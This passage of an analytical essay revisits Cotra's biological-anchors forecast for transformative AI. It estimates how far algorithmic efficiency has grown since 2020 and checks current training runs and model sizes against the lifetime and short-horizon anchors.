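| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.23-fold (MIT FutureTech experiments) | 120 | 10^28 | at the lifetime anchor |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 730 | 7 × 10^28 | just above the lifetime anchor |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 | near the short-horizon network |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI author's guess) | 1 million | 10^32 | between the short-horizon network and the genome anchor |

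If the requirement halves every 3.5 years, as Cotra assumed for the lifetime anchor, the same run would count as only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

These figures are imprecise because raising the yearly gain to the sixth power magnifies any error in it. The 95% confidence interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. At the lower end, a 10^26 FLOP run is equivalent to about 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, less than the lifetime anchor's median. At the upper end, it is equivalent to almost 10^37, more than the medium-horizon network needs. The interval around the sixfold estimate, from 2 to 50, is not much narrower.

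OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The Epoch AI author calculates from GPT-3 and its successors that training became two to five times as efficient each year. Over six years, gains at that rate would make a 10^26 FLOP run equivalent to a run of 6 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP without them.

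### Whether there is a yearly gain to measure

Multiplying by a constant factor each year assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large runs. Hans Gundlach and other researchers at MIT FutureTech tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the Epoch AI post describes. They trained a modern transformer and an LSTM, the kind of network used for language before transformers, and compared how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold, equivalent to 2.23-fold a year.

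Most of that advantage comes from two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of training smaller models on more data. Everything else the group examined contributed little.

The answer depends on the baseline. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so Cotra's "methods of 2020" include the switch to transformers, and an average rate that counts that switch poorly measures what researchers have gained since. The Chinchilla result came out in 2022, within the few years of research that Cotra's definition allows, so a team starting in 2020 might well have found it in time.

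The same allowance affects the whole conversion, because Cotra had already granted some of the progress since 2020. If two of the six years are subtracted, a 10^26 FLOP run becomes equivalent to 8 × 10^27 FLOP with threefold gains a year and 10^29 with sixfold gains. If five years are subtracted, the results are 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26, far below the lifetime anchor's median. The usual calculation subtracts nothing, which is too little, but five years is surely too much, since one project's trial and error isn't equal to the work of an entire industry.

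Better data raises a similar problem. The Epoch AI author thinks most of the measured progress may come from cleaner, more targeted and partly machine-written training text rather than better algorithms. Cotra estimated the computation that training would need if researchers already had suitable data and environments. On a strict reading, then, improvements in data shouldn't count towards the conversion, although she is unlikely to have been thinking of text written by models that didn't exist yet.

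Other considerations raise the figure. Most of the estimates measure *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and include little of the gain from later stages. On some science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, was equivalent to using roughly ten times the computation. Anthropic may also be ahead of the average. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data.

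The largest MIT experiment used only 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude, and a 10^26 run is three orders further on. If some methods work better in larger runs, gains measured in small experiments will understate the gains in frontier runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but cuts it by a factor of four at 10^25.

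A conversion based on error in predicting text would give a different answer for 2026 from one based on ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in the models' measured abilities didn't speed up to match. Researchers don't agree on why the two measures diverged.

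I would expect the true figure for a 10^26 run to be somewhere between 10^27 and 10^31 FLOP.

That range contains the central estimates for both the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network, so the conversion alone is not enough to determine which of them developers have reached.

### The small model that Cotra thought unlikely

Since 2020, developers have built many models that are far smaller than a brain and trained on quick feedback. Cotra had considered roughly this kind of model the lifetime anchor's best chance, but she called it "quite unlikely" that the small size would be enough and "somewhat unlikely" that the quick feedback would be.

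The table compares Cotra's figures with those for three openly documented models. It assumes two operations per parameter for each token and three tokens per subjective second, the reading speed she used for GPT-3.

| Model | FLOP per subjective second | Parameters | Lifetimes of experience | Training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's small model | 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 1,000 to 70,000 | 10^23 to 7 × 10^25 |
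| GPT-3 (2020) | 10^12 | 1.75 × 10^11 | 100 | 3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2 × 10^11 | 6.7 × 10^11 | 5,000 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^11 | 5,000 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Cotra's brain-sized model | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 | 650,000 | 6.5 × 10^30 |

DeepSeek-V3 fits Cotra's description in every column. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 runs at about twice the rate she allowed, or roughly the rate of two mouse brains by her estimate. For its 405 billion parameters and a horizon of one second, her scaling formula predicts about 3,300 lifetimes of experience, which is fairly close to the roughly 5,200 that Meta used.

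The strongest models may not be much larger. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov guessed that a typical model in the Claude Opus 4 series uses about 450 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 60 tokens for each of those parameters. These guesses imply that training took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and that the model runs at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. That rate is still more than 300 times below Cotra's figure for the brain.

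The match is less close on feedback. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, but developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, which often rewards a model only after finishing a whole task. This second stage greatly affects what a model can do. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

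Current models are useful partly because they were trained on longer horizons than Cotra's small model. But the longer horizons have taken less compute than Cotra feared, since Anthropic's total of under 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification that backslashN noted.

The date is a more serious difference, because Cotra's small model was supposed to work with the algorithms of 2020. If models of that size do become transformative, it will be partly because of methods that researchers found later. Matching them with 2020 methods might take a much bigger model and far more computation. Cotra judged the hypotheses by the amount of computation, so a small model's success could still support the short-horizon network hypothesis.

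### The case that the low weight was right

The largest training runs used more computation than a human upbringing by 2022, more than ten times as much by 2023 and more than a hundred times as much by 2025. The lifetime anchor's median is 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, training runs passed the equivalent of that amount between Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. If the anchor were a good guide, there would have been at least an even chance that one of these runs produced transformative AI.

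Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much the weight should fall. Suppose developers have reached 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, and this covers 55% of the lifetime curve, 15% of the short-horizon curve and 2% of everything else. These shares are rough guesses based on the central estimates and the shape of Cotra's curves. The absence of transformative AI then lowers a 5% weight on the lifetime anchor to about 2.4%, and a 30% weight to about 17%.

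This is real evidence against the hypothesis, but only weak evidence that 5% was a better starting weight than 30%. On the same assumptions, Cotra's weights gave about a 93% chance of no transformative AI at this level of computation, while the weights with 30% on the lifetime anchor gave about 80%. The outcome therefore favours Cotra's weights by only 1.2 to 1, and using sixfold gains hardly changes that.

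Even this ratio may be too generous to Cotra, because the calculation assumes that developers would have succeeded as soon as they had enough computation. They have tried only a handful of designs at the largest scale, and a model might also need a few years of use before its effect on economic growth became visible. The objections to her market argument also apply here, though less strongly now that companies are spending heavily and know what they are looking for.

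### The case that the anchor came close

A defender of the lifetime anchor can point out that these models write software and finish many tasks that take people hours, with no more computing power than a few mouse brains. By Cotra's 2022 reasoning, models that speed up AI research might be enough to start the transformation, and Anthropic now treats that prospect as close enough to plan for. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid letting AI systems improve their successors without human oversight. A colleague quoted by IT之家 expected progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

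If a run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP produces transformative AI in the next few years, the raw total will be only a hundred or a thousand times that of a human upbringing. That would be well ahead of the slow decline Cotra assumed for the lifetime hypothesis. The result would favor Cannell and Byrnes even more. They forecast what training would eventually take with good algorithms, so raw figures are a fair test of their claims.

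Training runs since 2020 aren't a fair test of the weight Cotra gave the lifetime anchor. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 2028 would be equivalent to 6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithms improved at the MIT rate, 7 × 10^30 if they improved threefold a year, and 2 × 10^33 if they improved sixfold a year. The last two figures are closer to the short-horizon network and the genome anchor than to the lifetime anchor. Early success would therefore support a larger lifetime weight only if algorithms have improved slowly since 2020. Astral Codex Ten says the forecast was too late because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, which fits badly with the idea that she underrated this anchor.

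### Results that would favour each reading

Researchers could narrow the range considerably by training models with a 2020 recipe and a current one, at 10^22 FLOP and above, and measuring the gap in ability. The Epoch AI author wants such tests at larger scales, with separate measurements of the gains from data and from later training. If six years of progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 or less, and transformative AI then arrived with runs of around 10^26 FLOP, the lifetime anchor would have deserved far more than 5%. If the factor was 50,000, the same arrival would mostly support the short-horizon network anchor.

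Larger runs will test the low weight more directly. Nesov expects a run of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for an Anthropic model whose pretraining the company has delayed until January 2027. Seven years of threefold annual gains would make that worth 3 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, beyond most of the lifetime curve. If models trained on that scale still fail to transform the economy after several years of use, most of the lifetime hypothesis will have been ruled out. The same would be true if transformative AI arrived only after developers built models that run at 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, because the brain-sized networks that Cotra favoured would then have been the better guide.
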